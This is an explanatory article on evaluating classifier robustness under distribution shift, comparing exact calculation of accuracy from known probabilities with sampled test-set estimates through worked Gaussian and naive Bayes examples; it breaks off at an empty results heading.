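# Exact versus sampled evaluation of classifier robustness under known distribution shift

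## What exact and sampled evaluation measure

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a diagnosis for a patient's test results. Developers normally fit the rule to labelled examples, test it on others they held back (the test set), and report the share it labels correctly. That share is an estimate that depends on which cases ended up in the test set. It also describes the conditions under which those cases were collected, which may differ from the conditions in which the classifier is later used. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift.

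Researchers occasionally know the probability of every combination of input and label, both before and after the shift. Exact evaluation uses these probabilities to calculate a classifier's accuracy without a test set. Sampled evaluation estimates that accuracy from a finite number of labelled cases.

### Two distributions and three kinds of shift

Each input x has a correct label y, and a classifier is a function h that assigns a label h(x) to every x. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, require h to be deterministic, so it always gives the same input the same label. If two patients with identical records can have different diseases, no such function can be right every time. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on it.

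The training distribution, P, assigns a probability P(x, y) to each pair of input x and label y, and the training data are random draws from it. The shifted distribution, Q, assigns different probabilities to the pairs. Either distribution can be factored in two ways, which for Q are Q(x, y) = Q(x)·Q(y|x) = Q(y)·Q(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) classifies shifts by which factor is unchanged from training.

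Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, Q(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. An example is a program that detects opinions in social media posts, trained on one platform and used on another. A given post expresses the same opinion on either platform, but the mix of posts differs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives a starker example, in which a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them.

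Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, changes the class frequencies Q(y) but not the distribution of inputs within each class. For example, a case-control study recruits as many infected people as healthy ones, whereas infection may be rare in the general population. The distribution of inputs from infected people is the same in both settings.

Concept shift changes Q(y|x) itself. Whether an article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is, so the label for the same article can change when the system is used in another city.

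The three kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones. In a study with equal numbers of both, a person with the symptom has a 90% chance of infection. In a population where 1% are infected, the chance is about 8%. Label shift has changed the posterior (the probability of each label given the input), although the disease is the same. Damke and Hüllermeier therefore choose between covariate and label shift mostly by whether the input is assumed to cause the label or the label to cause the input. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines concept shift slightly differently, as a change in both the posterior and the inputs within each class, and ranks it as the hardest kind for any learning method because the training data don't reflect the change.

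No such ranking applies when the evaluator has Q in full, because the calculation is the same whichever factor changed. But Q is hard to obtain in full. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, hold that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of all three.

### Accuracy as a sum and as an average

When inputs and labels take finitely many values, the accuracy of h under Q is the total probability of the pairs it gets right:

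A(h) = Σ Q(x, y), over all pairs (x, y) with h(x) = y.

If x is continuous, an integral over x replaces the sum. Sampled evaluation draws n labelled cases from Q, scores each case 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages the scores. If the cases are independent and the true accuracy is a, this average has a standard error of √(a(1−a)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies these formulas to tests of language models by treating the test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

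A problem with four possible outcomes is small enough to work by hand. The input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label y is 1 with probability 0.9 when x = 1, and with probability 0.3 when x = 0. The classifier predicts y = x.

| Input x | Label y | Probability P(x, y) | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 | wrong |
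| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0 | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0 | right |

The accuracy is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. At each input the classifier picks the more probable label, so no other classifier does better, and the Bayes error is 0.20. (A different mix of inputs would give a different total.)

If an evaluator has only a test set of 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, and a typical 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. Only about one in ten such tests would have exactly 80 correct answers. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so narrowing the interval to ±1 point takes 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.01², or about 6,150 cases, and the result is still only an estimate of the value obtained exactly by adding two numbers in the table.

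Small differences between models are hard to detect even with larger test sets. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) compares eight network configurations on 10,000 held-out cases. One scored 88.77% and another 88.52%. The 95% intervals for their error rates, 10.62–11.86% and 10.87–12.12%, mostly overlap. (These are Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 100%.) For such comparisons, Miller recommends taking the difference between two models case by case on the same test set, because both tend to fail on the same hard cases and much of the noise cancels.

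The simple formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they may not be. On reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, Miller found that the correct standard error could be about three times the naive one. In his worst example, it was 1.34 points rather than 0.44. Ten scans of the same patient would also not be independent. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a standard collection of small labelled photographs, gives another condition, that the classifier must not depend on the test set. It also points out that researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution behind their test set, which makes it hard to argue that a newly collected set comes from the same distribution.

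Measuring the effect of a shift by sampling requires two estimates, one on each side of the shift, and the difference between them includes the errors of both. Gardner and colleagues call this difference the shift gap. In their benchmark of real tabular data, a model that predicts whether people voted lost 2.58 points when tested on another geographic region, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A model that predicts receipt of food stamps lost a similar 2.39 points, with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% interval for the food stamp model is far from zero, but the interval for the voting model runs from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.6, even though the benchmark was meant to include only tasks with a statistically significant gap.

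### Errors that average accuracy hides

Accuracy counts all errors equally. For example, suppose two classifiers each screen the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a dangerous disease. The first misses 5 of the 50 and raises 45 false alarms. The second labels everyone healthy and misses all 50. Both make 50 errors, so both have an accuracy of 95%. Recall is the share of a class's cases that the classifier labels correctly. For the disease, it is 90% for the first classifier and zero for the second. The miss rate is one minus recall.

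Label shift can make accuracy more misleading. If the share of patients with the disease falls from 5% to 1%, the accuracy of a classifier that labels everyone healthy rises from 95% to 99%, though it still misses every case. This happens because accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by class frequency, and label shift changes only the weights.

Safety metrics measure harmful error rather than average error. One is the miss rate on a dangerous class. Another is the error rate among accepted predictions, which matters when a system acts on its more reliable predictions and passes the rest to a person. A third is the probability of a rare failure. For high-risk uses such as diagnosis and self-driving cars, Detavernier and De Bock argue that 99% accuracy is not enough, because the user also wants to know whether a given prediction falls in the other 1%. They rank predictions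 from most to least reliable and plot the accuracy of the top N against the share accepted. With a good ranking, accuracy rises as the system accepts fewer predictions. When the system accepts every prediction, any ranking gives the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

The four-cell table gives all of these figures except the rare failure. Recall for label 1 is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%, so the classifier misses a quarter of those cases even though its accuracy is 80%. Recall for label 0 is 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%. A system that accepts predictions only at x = 1 covers half of all cases and is right on 90% of those.

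Sampled versions of these metrics are often noisier than sampled accuracy because each uses only some of the test cases. A test set of 100 cases from the table contains about 60 with label 1, so the standard error is 5.6 points for recall and 4 for accuracy. If a dangerous class makes up 1% of cases, a test set of 10,000 includes only about 100 of them. For rarer failures, a test may record no errors even though the true rate is above zero.

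### Two meanings of "robust"

Gardner and colleagues study robustness as a small shift gap, meaning that the classifier loses little accuracy when conditions change. Other work uses the word for predictions that stay the same under some disturbance. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) frames this second sense as a question about a single case: "Would the prediction change?"

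The disturbance in that line of work mixes the classifier's learned distribution with a share ε of any other distribution. A prediction's robustness is the smallest ε at which the predicted label can flip. Detavernier and De Bock proved that this value equals d/(1+d), where d is the joint probability of the input and its most likely label minus that of the input and its second most likely label. For a classifier that has learned the four-cell table perfectly, d is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 at x = 1, which gives ε of about 0.29. At x = 0, d is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 and ε is about 0.17, so a smaller disturbance can flip the prediction there.

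This calculation uses neither true labels nor Q. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, see this as its strength, because telling how far an unknown test distribution lies from the training distribution requires labelled data from the test distribution.

A classifier can be entirely robust in one sense without being robust in the other. A classifier that always predicts 1 never changes its answer under any shift of inputs, and in the four-cell problem it is right 60% of the time. Another classifier can keep its accuracy while trading one set of errors for another. This is a reason to measure stability with something other than accuracy, so that skill at the task doesn't affect the result. The constant classifier would count as robust on such a measure. But the measure is a poor guide to harm, because a classifier that declares every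 patient healthy is also perfectly stable. Accuracy and miss rates under Q need labels, and a specified distribution makes both computable.

### Three situations called exact

Sometimes every metric can be computed from a formula or a finite sum, as with the four-cell table and some problems with Gaussian (bell-shaped) data. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a closed formula for the Bayes error of two equally frequent Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and uses numerical integration when there are more classes. Researchers sometimes sample even when they could compute the metrics exactly. In their 2025 experiments, Detavernier and De Bock specified every probability of an artificial problem with three classes and four features of two to four values each, then drew 1,000 test cases. At an accuracy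 of 80%, that would leave a standard error of about 1.3 points, which a finite sum would have removed.

With realistic images, only part of the calculation may be exact. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a normalizing flow for each class of image. A normalizing flow is a generative model that can both produce new images and compute the probability density of any given image, so Bayes' rule yields the exact posterior for each image. But accuracy is an average over all possible images, which are too many to add up, so the researchers score their classifiers on generated samples. Similarly, Theisen and colleagues compute the Bayes error of their generative models but measure the errors of trained networks on 10,000 generated test cases.

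An exact posterior can still make sampling far more efficient. In the four-cell problem, an evaluator can score each sampled input by the probability that the prediction is right, 0.9 at x = 1 and 0.7 at x = 0, instead of drawing a label and scoring the prediction 1 or 0. This reduces the variance per case from 0.16 to 0.01, so the standard error of a 100-case test falls from 4 percentage points to 1. A margin of error of ±1 point at 95% confidence then requires about 385 cases instead of 6,150. For language models that answer in a single word or symbol, Miller similarly recommends using the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, when available, instead of sampling an answer.

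A simulator is a still weaker case. The developers of a driving simulator know its settings for rain, daylight, traffic and sensor noise, and the program can produce unlimited labelled scenes. However, the probability of a particular image is an integral over every combination of settings that could have produced it, which in general nobody can compute, so neither the sum nor the posterior is available. Knowing the settings does make Q reproducible and test cases easy to generate. With a million scenes, the standard error at 80% accuracy falls to 0.04 percentage points. This is still sampled rather than exact evaluation, because knowing how the scenes are generated doesn't provide their probabilities.

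Exact evaluation is also exact only for the specified distribution. Theisen and colleagues describe their result as the "exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution". Khorasani and colleagues treat their flows as the full definition of a synthetic world, and say the main limitation is that this world may not resemble the real photographs it is based on.

### Variation that remains

Exact evaluation removes the randomness that comes from sampling a test set. It gives the accuracy of one particular function h, which is usually the product of a training process that is itself random.

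The four-cell problem shows how large that effect can be. Suppose a developer collects ten training cases, five at each value of x, and has the classifier predict the majority label at each. At x = 0 the true chance of label 1 is 0.3, so three or more of the five cases have label 1 about 16% of the time. At x = 1, three or more have label 0 in just under 1% of training sets. About 83% of training sets produce the classifier y = x, which has an accuracy of 80%, and most of the others produce the rule "always predict 1", which has an accuracy of 60%. The exact accuracy averages 76.4% over all training sets, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, twice the standard error of the 100-case test.

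Training also adds variation when it uses random starting values or a random order of examples. Khorasani and colleagues average their results over three random seeds and report the spread. In 2025, Detavernier and De Bock drew ten shifts for each setting and ten training sets for each shift, then plotted the mean and standard deviation across the 100 resulting classifiers. Whether this spread counts as error depends on the question. A hospital that has bought one trained classifier needs that classifier's accuracy, while someone recommending a training method also needs the spread.

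Both exact and sampled results also depend on the choice of the shifted distribution, Q. Khorasani and colleagues changed the class frequencies of their synthetic images until the shifted distribution had a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) of 0.293 nats from the original, and accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%. When they instead added random noise to the images, the divergence was comparable, but accuracy fell to about 77%. If they had tested only the change in class frequencies, the classifiers would have looked almost immune to shift, even with an exact calculation in place of generated test samples.

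## Linear classifiers on Gaussian data: accuracy from a formula

Many classifiers, including logistic regression, multiply each feature of an input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the total does too, and its mean and variance determine the classifier's recall exactly.

### Recall from a mean and a variance

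Let x be the list of features and w the list of weights. The score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the classifier predicts the positive class when the score exceeds a threshold b. Suppose the inputs of the positive class are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which holds each feature's variance and how much features vary together. The score then has mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. For independent features with variance 1, the score's variance is w₁² + w₂² + ….

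Recall for the positive class is the probability that the score exceeds b. Since b lies (w·μ − b)/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations below the mean score,

recall = Φ((w·μ − b)/√(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. For the negative class the score has to fall below b, so the numerator is b − w·μ, with that class's own mean and covariance. Weighting the two recalls by the class frequencies gives the accuracy.

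If a single feature has mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, a threshold of 0 gives a recall of Φ(1), or 84.1%, for each class.

A shift changes only the values that go into the formula. Label shift changes the class frequencies, a sensor that starts reading low changes μ, and a noisier sensor changes Σ. If the standard deviation in the example doubles, recall falls to Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) treats a more general case, in which two classes with opposite means have those means multiplied by α, their standard deviation multiplied by γ, and a displacement in a random direction added. For a linear classifier with threshold 0, substitution multiplies the number inside Φ by α/γ and adds a term from the displacement, which becomes negligible when there are many features. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier at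 84.1% drops to 75.8% and one at 97.7% drops to 91.9%. (The researchers offer this as one explanation of the linear trends they observed between accuracies on two distributions.)

### Fewer positives at the same accuracy

In the one-feature example, both classes have the same recall, so accuracy stays at 84.1% when label shift changes the class balance. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, does change.

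Out of 1,000 cases split equally between the two classes, the classifier finds 421 of the 500 positives and raises 79 false alarms, for a precision of 84.1%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are positive, it finds 84 of them and raises 143 false alarms, so precision falls to 37.1%. A test set from the training distribution would not show this drop, however large it was, unless the evaluator reweighted the results to the new class frequencies.

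Raising the threshold corrects for the shift. The log-odds of the positive class at x are 2x + ln(0.1/0.9), which equal zero at x = ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. This threshold gives the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on the shifted distribution.

| Positives | Threshold | Recall on positives | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 0 | 84.1% | 37.1% | 84.1% |
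| 10% | 1.10 | 46.1% | 74.1% | 93.0% |

Accuracy rises by almost 9 points, but the classifier now misses more than half of the positives and is only 3 points more accurate than a rule that labels everything negative. Whether the new threshold is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. If a missed positive does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the rarity of positives, and the best threshold is the original 0.

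### When the class frequency is an estimate

The calculation above assumes the 10% positive rate is known, but in practice evaluators often have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The classifier with threshold 0 flags 22.7% of cases when 10% are positive, so counting alarms overestimates the rate. Under label shift, recall and the false alarm rate are the same as in training, so the "adjusted count" method corrects the estimate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the fraction flagged and dividing by recall minus the false alarm rate: (0.227 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159) = 0.10.

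Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, tested whether confidence intervals around such estimates contain the true class frequency as often as they should. He simulated one feature, distributed as N(0,1) in the negative class and as either N(1,1) or N(2.5,1) in the positive class. Each run drew an unlabelled test sample with a different share of positives from the training data, applied up to ten estimation methods, and checked whether their 90% intervals contained the true share. There were 100 runs per setting. In some settings Tasche drew 100 labelled training cases as well. In others he computed recall and the false alarm rate with Φ, as though the training sample were infinite. (One family of methods averages the predicted probabilities instead of counting labels, and for that he used numerical integration.)

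One comparison isolates how much it helps to know those rates exactly. The positive class made up 33% of the training distribution and 20% of the shifted distribution, the classes were well separated, and each test sample had 500 cases.

| Recall and false alarm rate | How the intervals were built | Width of interval | Contained the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed exactly | Standard formulas | 7–8.5 points | 86–92% of runs |
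| Estimated from 100 cases | Standard formulas | 7–8.5 points | 64–75% |
| Estimated from 100 cases | Bootstrap | 12–17 points | 91–95% |

The ranges cover five estimation methods. With only 100 runs, measured coverage has a standard error of 3 points when true coverage is 90%, so the first and last rows are consistent with intervals that work as intended, but the middle row is not. Its intervals are as narrow as those in the first row because the standard formulas account for chance in the test sample but not for error in the estimated rates. The bootstrap includes that error by redrawing cases with replacement from both samples and repeating the whole estimate each time. The same mistake is easy to make with the recall formula, because an evaluator who puts estimated means and variances into it gets a figure with several decimal places and no indication that the inputs were estimated.

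Tasche also found that a published method, "error adjusted bootstrapping", can fail badly. Daughton and Paul had proposed it earlier in 2019 and shown an example in which it worked. On test samples of 50 cases, its intervals contained the true share of positives in 93–95% of runs when that share went from 33% in training to 20% in testing. When the share went from 67% to 20%, coverage was only 14–22%, and the estimates averaged 38–39%, roughly double the true value. An evaluation on one dataset with a moderate shift would not have revealed this failure.

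He describes most of his findings as "suggestive and illustrative only", and the simulation covers label shift alone. Its negative findings are more reliable, since a method that fails on two bell curves is unlikely to do much better on complicated data. Positive findings need testing on other data, and *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) reports some of those tests. They first reused the Gaussian set-up, with five degrees of separation between the classes and 1,010 test samples whose share of positives ranged from 0 to 100%. Their Bayesian method gave the narrowest 90% intervals without losing coverage once the classes were fairly well separated (means at least 1.5 standard deviations apart). It did the same on data about HIV's resistance to antibodies and on most of the product and film reviews they tried. But they built the antibody and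 review test samples by drawing from labelled pools at chosen class frequencies, so label shift was true by construction. The tests therefore show that the result doesn't depend on Gaussian classes, but not how often real populations differ by label shift alone.

Known-truth tests are also useful for intervals around accuracy itself. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) draws right-or-wrong results with a chosen true success rate and counts how often various 95% intervals contain it. Bootstrap intervals do poorly when samples are small and success rates are high, and the paper suggests adding one or two imaginary successes and failures to the data. For the simplest interval, coverage can be calculated without simulation. If a classifier's true accuracy is 98% and the test set has 50 cases, 36% of test sets will contain no errors.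 The usual formula then gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which misses the true accuracy. Summing over all 51 possible results gives a coverage of about 64% for a nominal 95% interval.

### A feature that stops being reliable

A shift that removes or reverses a feature's relation to the label is more damaging than a change in class frequencies, which leaves each feature as informative as before. For instance, an X-ray classifier might rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves mainly on images of sicker patients. Researchers call such features spurious, and call features with a stable relation to the label core features.

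The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the core feature x₁ and the unreliable feature x₂ are independent, with distributions N(y, 1) and N(ay, 1). In training a = 2, so the unreliable feature is more informative than the core feature. A shift changes a. This is concept shift because the log-odds of the positive label are 2(x₁ + ax₂), so the more likely label for a given input can change when a changes.

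The best weights for the training data follow from a standard result. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) derives them as 2Σ⁻¹μ for Gaussian classes with opposite means, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) notes that when the features are independent with variance 1, the best direction is just the difference between the class means. Here the means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the best weights are proportional to w = (1, 2), with a threshold of 0. The score has mean 1 + 2a in the positive class and variance 1² + 2² = 5. By symmetry both classes have the same recall, so

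accuracy = Φ((1 + 2a)/√5).

A classifier that uses only the core feature has an accuracy of Φ(1) regardless of a. The best classifier for a given a has weights (1, a) and an accuracy of Φ(√(1 + a²)).

| a | Trained classifier, w = (1, 2) | Core feature only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 98.7% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.62 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| 0 | 67.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
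| −2 | 9.0% | 84.1% | 98.7% |

The last column separates two causes of lost accuracy that look the same on a test set. At a = 0 the trained classifier loses about 31 points. Roughly 15 are unavoidable, because the unreliable feature now carries no information, and about 17 come from the weight the classifier still puts on that feature. At a = −2 the problem is exactly as easy as in training, so the whole loss comes from the weights. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* has the same result for a subgroup in which the spurious feature changes sign. A classifier fitted to that subgroup does as well there as the original does on the rest of the data.

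The two classifiers have equal accuracy when (1 + 2a)/√5 = 1, which gives a = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. Using the unreliable feature at its trained weight improves accuracy only when a is above that value. On the training distribution, the trained classifier is 14.6 percentage points more accurate. A larger test set from that distribution would estimate this difference more precisely, but it would not show that the trained classifier becomes the less accurate one when a falls below 0.62.

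A smaller weight on the unreliable feature is a compromise. With w = (1, 0.5), the accuracy is 96.3% at a = 2, 81.4% at a = 0 and 50% at a = −2. This loses 2.4 points in training conditions and gains 14 if the unreliable feature becomes noise. The formula makes it easy to compare all possible weights before collecting shifted data.

Other studies use similar calculations. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) derives an accuracy of Φ((1 + R)/√(σ²core + R²σ²spu)) for inputs on which the two features agree, where R is the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature and the σ² terms are the features' variances. When both variances are 1 and R = 2, this matches the formula above at a = 1. The paper shows that ordinary supervised training in its set-up leads to an R above 1.51. If the spurious feature has no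 noise and the core feature has variance 1, accuracy in training conditions is then about 99.4% or higher. As in the table, a classifier can score highly on familiar data while putting most of its weight on the spurious feature.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) instead models an unreliable spurious feature as one that keeps its strength but agrees with the label only 90% of the time. A linear classifier's accuracy is then 0.9 times one Φ term, for cases where the features agree, plus 0.1 times another, for cases where they disagree. A shift in the rate of agreement changes only those two weights. The core feature has a standard deviation of 0.15 around means of ±1, so a classifier using it alone would fail about once in 100 billion cases, a rate that the formula gives directly but that is too low to estimate by ordinary sampling.

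### Finding the value of a in use

The formula gives the crossing point, 0.62, but not the value of a where the classifier will be used. That value has to come from data or from knowledge of what produces the feature.

The average of y·x₂ over n labelled cases from the new conditions estimates a with a standard error of 1/√n, or 0.1 for a hundred cases. If the true value is near 0.62, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.82, and the trained classifier's accuracy goes from 79% to 88% across that range. A hundred cases are therefore too few to say which classifier is better. Using them to estimate a and applying the formula still measures the trained classifier's accuracy more precisely than counting correct answers, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points instead of 3.7. This gain depends on the rest of the specification being right, including the Gaussian shape, the variances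 and the behaviour of the core feature.

Unlabelled data can be misleading here. The class means become (1, −2) and (−1, 2) if only the unreliable feature reverses, and (−1, 2) and (1, −2) if only the core feature does. With equal classes, both shifts produce the same distribution of inputs, but the trained classifier's accuracy is 9.0% after the first and 91.0% after the second. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, so the evaluator needs either some labels or a good reason to believe that the core feature still has the same relationship to the class.

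### Where the training data are thin

Most covariate shifts don't fit the recall formula. If the overall input distribution shifts but remains Gaussian, and the probability of each label given the input stays fixed, the inputs within each class are generally not Gaussian. Bayram and Ahmed (2023) specified 18 problems of this kind in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* and measured accuracy by sampling.

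The inputs had two or four features and followed a standard Gaussian distribution in training. The shifts moved the mean, stretched the distribution, rotated it, or combined these changes. A fixed function gave the probability of the positive label at every input. In half the problems, this function was an S-shaped curve with a single boundary between the classes. In the rest, it was a sine wave, which makes the more probable label alternate across the input space. The researchers trained five standard types of classifier on 20,000 cases, then tested them on 20,000 from the training distribution and 20,000 from the shifted one.

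They also split the input space by the density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), into a region where the ratio is above 1, so inputs are more common after the shift than in training, and a region where it is at most 1. Because both densities are Gaussian, the boundary between the regions has a formula. For example, when the mean moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the boundary is the line x₁ = 1.5, halfway between the two means. The region beyond it holds 93.3% of shifted inputs but only 6.7% of training inputs, so an ordinary test set would have only about one case in 15 from that region. The difference, 86.6 points, is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

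Bayram and Ahmed then tested each classifier on 10,000 cases from each region. In most experiments, accuracy was higher in the region that the training data covered well. The gap was wide in the hardest four-feature problem, which combined a sine-wave rule with a shift that moved, stretched and rotated the inputs. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 91.9% where the density ratio was at most 1 and 60.4% where it was above 1. Its overall accuracy fell from 92.0% to 65.4%, which implies that about five in six shifted cases had a ratio above 1. Sampling error is about half a point at this sample size, far too small to explain the 31-point gap between the regions.

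The study's robustness rankings need more careful interpretation. With two features, random forests were the most robust classifiers, losing at most 2.1% of their accuracy in any of the 12 experiments. In the hardest four-feature problem they lost 28.9%, while logistic regression and naive Bayes (a classifier that treats features as independent within each class) lost less than 1%. Those two were only about 50% accurate before the shift, so they had little accuracy to lose.

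The labels also seem to differ from the stated specification. If the researchers had drawn them at random with the sine-wave probabilities, no classifier could have exceeded about 82% accuracy on the training distribution in that four-feature problem, yet the random forest reached 92%. Presumably each input received its more probable label, which would make the Bayes error zero. Readers can make this kind of check when a problem is fully specified.

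### Nonlinear classifiers in many dimensions

A linear classifier is easy to evaluate because its decision depends only on whether the score, a single Gaussian variable, exceeds a threshold, however many features there are. A random forest or neural network divides the input space into irregular regions, and its recall for a class is the integral of that class's density over the regions assigned to it. Approximating that integral on a grid with 100 points per side takes 10,000 points for two features, 100 million for four and 10²⁰ for ten. A few nonlinear rules don't need a grid. For example, if the features are independent and have equal variance, the chi-square distribution gives the recall of a rule that predicts the positive class within a fixed distance of that class's mean.

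The theorem in *Accuracy on the Line* covers only linear classifiers, so the researchers used simulation to see whether nonlinear ones behave similarly. They generated Gaussian data with 100,000 features and tested classifiers such as nearest neighbours, which labels an input according to the most similar training cases. These classifiers followed the same pattern, although the researchers note that the theorem does not directly imply this.

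Sampling from a known distribution still has advantages over using an ordinary test set. The evaluator can choose how many cases to draw from each class or region, then combine the results using the true probabilities. For a class that makes up 1% of cases, a recall of 90% has a standard error of 3 points in a natural sample of 10,000. Drawing 10,000 cases from that class reduces the standard error to 0.3 points. To estimate accuracy, the evaluator can also score each prediction by the exact posterior probability of the predicted class, as in the four-cell problem.

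## A naive Bayes classifier on 216 outcomes: accuracy by summation

If a problem has a limited number of possible inputs, a sum like the one used for the four-cell table gives the exact accuracy of any classifier. The artificial problem in Detavernier and De Bock's 2025 experiment on detecting unreliable predictions is small enough for this. It has three classes and four features with 2, 3, 3 and 4 possible values, which makes 72 different inputs and 216 pairs of input and label. The researchers nevertheless measured their results on 1,000 sampled cases.

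### Training and test distributions

The shifted distribution, Q, stays the same throughout the experiment. It is a mixture of a structured distribution (70%) and a random one (30%). In the structured part, the three classes have frequencies of 40%, 35% and 25%. Within each class, each feature takes one typical value with probability 85%, and the other values share the remaining 15% equally. For the random part, Detavernier and De Bock drew a random number for each of the 216 pairs and rescaled them to sum to 1.

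The training distribution mixes Q with a new random distribution S:

P = (1 − γ)Q + γS,

where γ is 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Training sets have 25, 50 or 100 cases. With ten versions of S and ten training sets from each, there are 100 classifiers for every combination of γ and training size, and 900 in all.

The classifiers are naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. The probability of class c with feature values f₁ to f₄ is the product P(c)·P(f₁|c)·P(f₂|c)·P(f₃|c)·P(f₄|c), and the classifier predicts the class with the largest product. This takes 26 separate numbers, compared with 215 for an unrestricted distribution over all the pairs. The classifier estimates them by counting training cases, adding a small constant to every count so that a value that never occurs in a class in the training data doesn't get a probability of zero. The independence assumption holds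 for the structured part of Q but not for the random part.

### Which predictions to trust

The experiment compares seven measures for ranking predictions from most to least reliable. Five of them estimate uncertainty. The simplest is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label. Another is the entropy of the three class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all three are equal.

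The remaining three use an ensemble of ten classifiers, each trained on a bootstrap sample of the training data. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's average probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty (the part due to chance in the data) is the average of the ten classifiers' entropies, and epistemic uncertainty (the part due to limited knowledge) is total minus aleatoric. For example, if there are two classes and five classifiers give the first a 90% chance while the other five give it 10%, total uncertainty is 1 bit and aleatoric uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among the classifiers.

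Robustness measures instead ask how much the classifier's learned distribution could change before the prediction does. Global robustness is the measure applied earlier to the four-cell table, with a disturbance that replaces a share ε of the whole distribution. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on the same input with the runner-up label. If Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top two labels at that input, the prediction flips once ε reaches (1 − ε)Δ, which gives

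global robustness = Δ/(1 + Δ).

Local robustness replaces a share ε of each factor in the naive Bayes product separately. In the worst case, every factor for the predicted class is multiplied by 1 − ε, and every factor for a rival class is multiplied by 1 − ε and then increased by ε. The prediction flips when the product of the rival's original factors, each increased by ε/(1 − ε), reaches the predicted class's original product. This ε has no closed formula, but a simple numerical search finds it.

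An example shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier has learned the structured part of Q exactly and none of the random part. Classes A, B and C have frequencies of 40%, 35% and 25%. A and B share a typical value for the two-valued feature, C has the other, and all three classes have different typical values for the remaining features. The last column shows the true chance of a correct prediction under Q, with the random part spread evenly over the 216 pairs.

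| Input | Predicted label | Classifier's own probability | Global robustness | Local robustness | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values typical of A | A | 99.95% | 0.173 | 0.333 | 98.1% |
| Same, but fourth value typical of no class | A | 99.2% | 0.012 | 0.173 | 77.8% |
| First value typical of A and B, second of A, third and fourth of B | B | 93.6% | 0.015 | 0.107 | 78.1% |

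The predictions in the last two rows are about equally likely to be right, although the classifier's own probabilities imply error rates of 0.8% and 6.4%. Its probabilities are too high because it ignores the random part, which makes up a larger share of cases at rare inputs than at common ones. Global robustness is almost the same for the two predictions, because Δ equals the probability of the input times the gap between the top two posteriors, so a rare input gets a low value even if the classifier is confident. Local robustness ranks the middle row well above the last, as the classifier's own probability does.

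### What the experiment found

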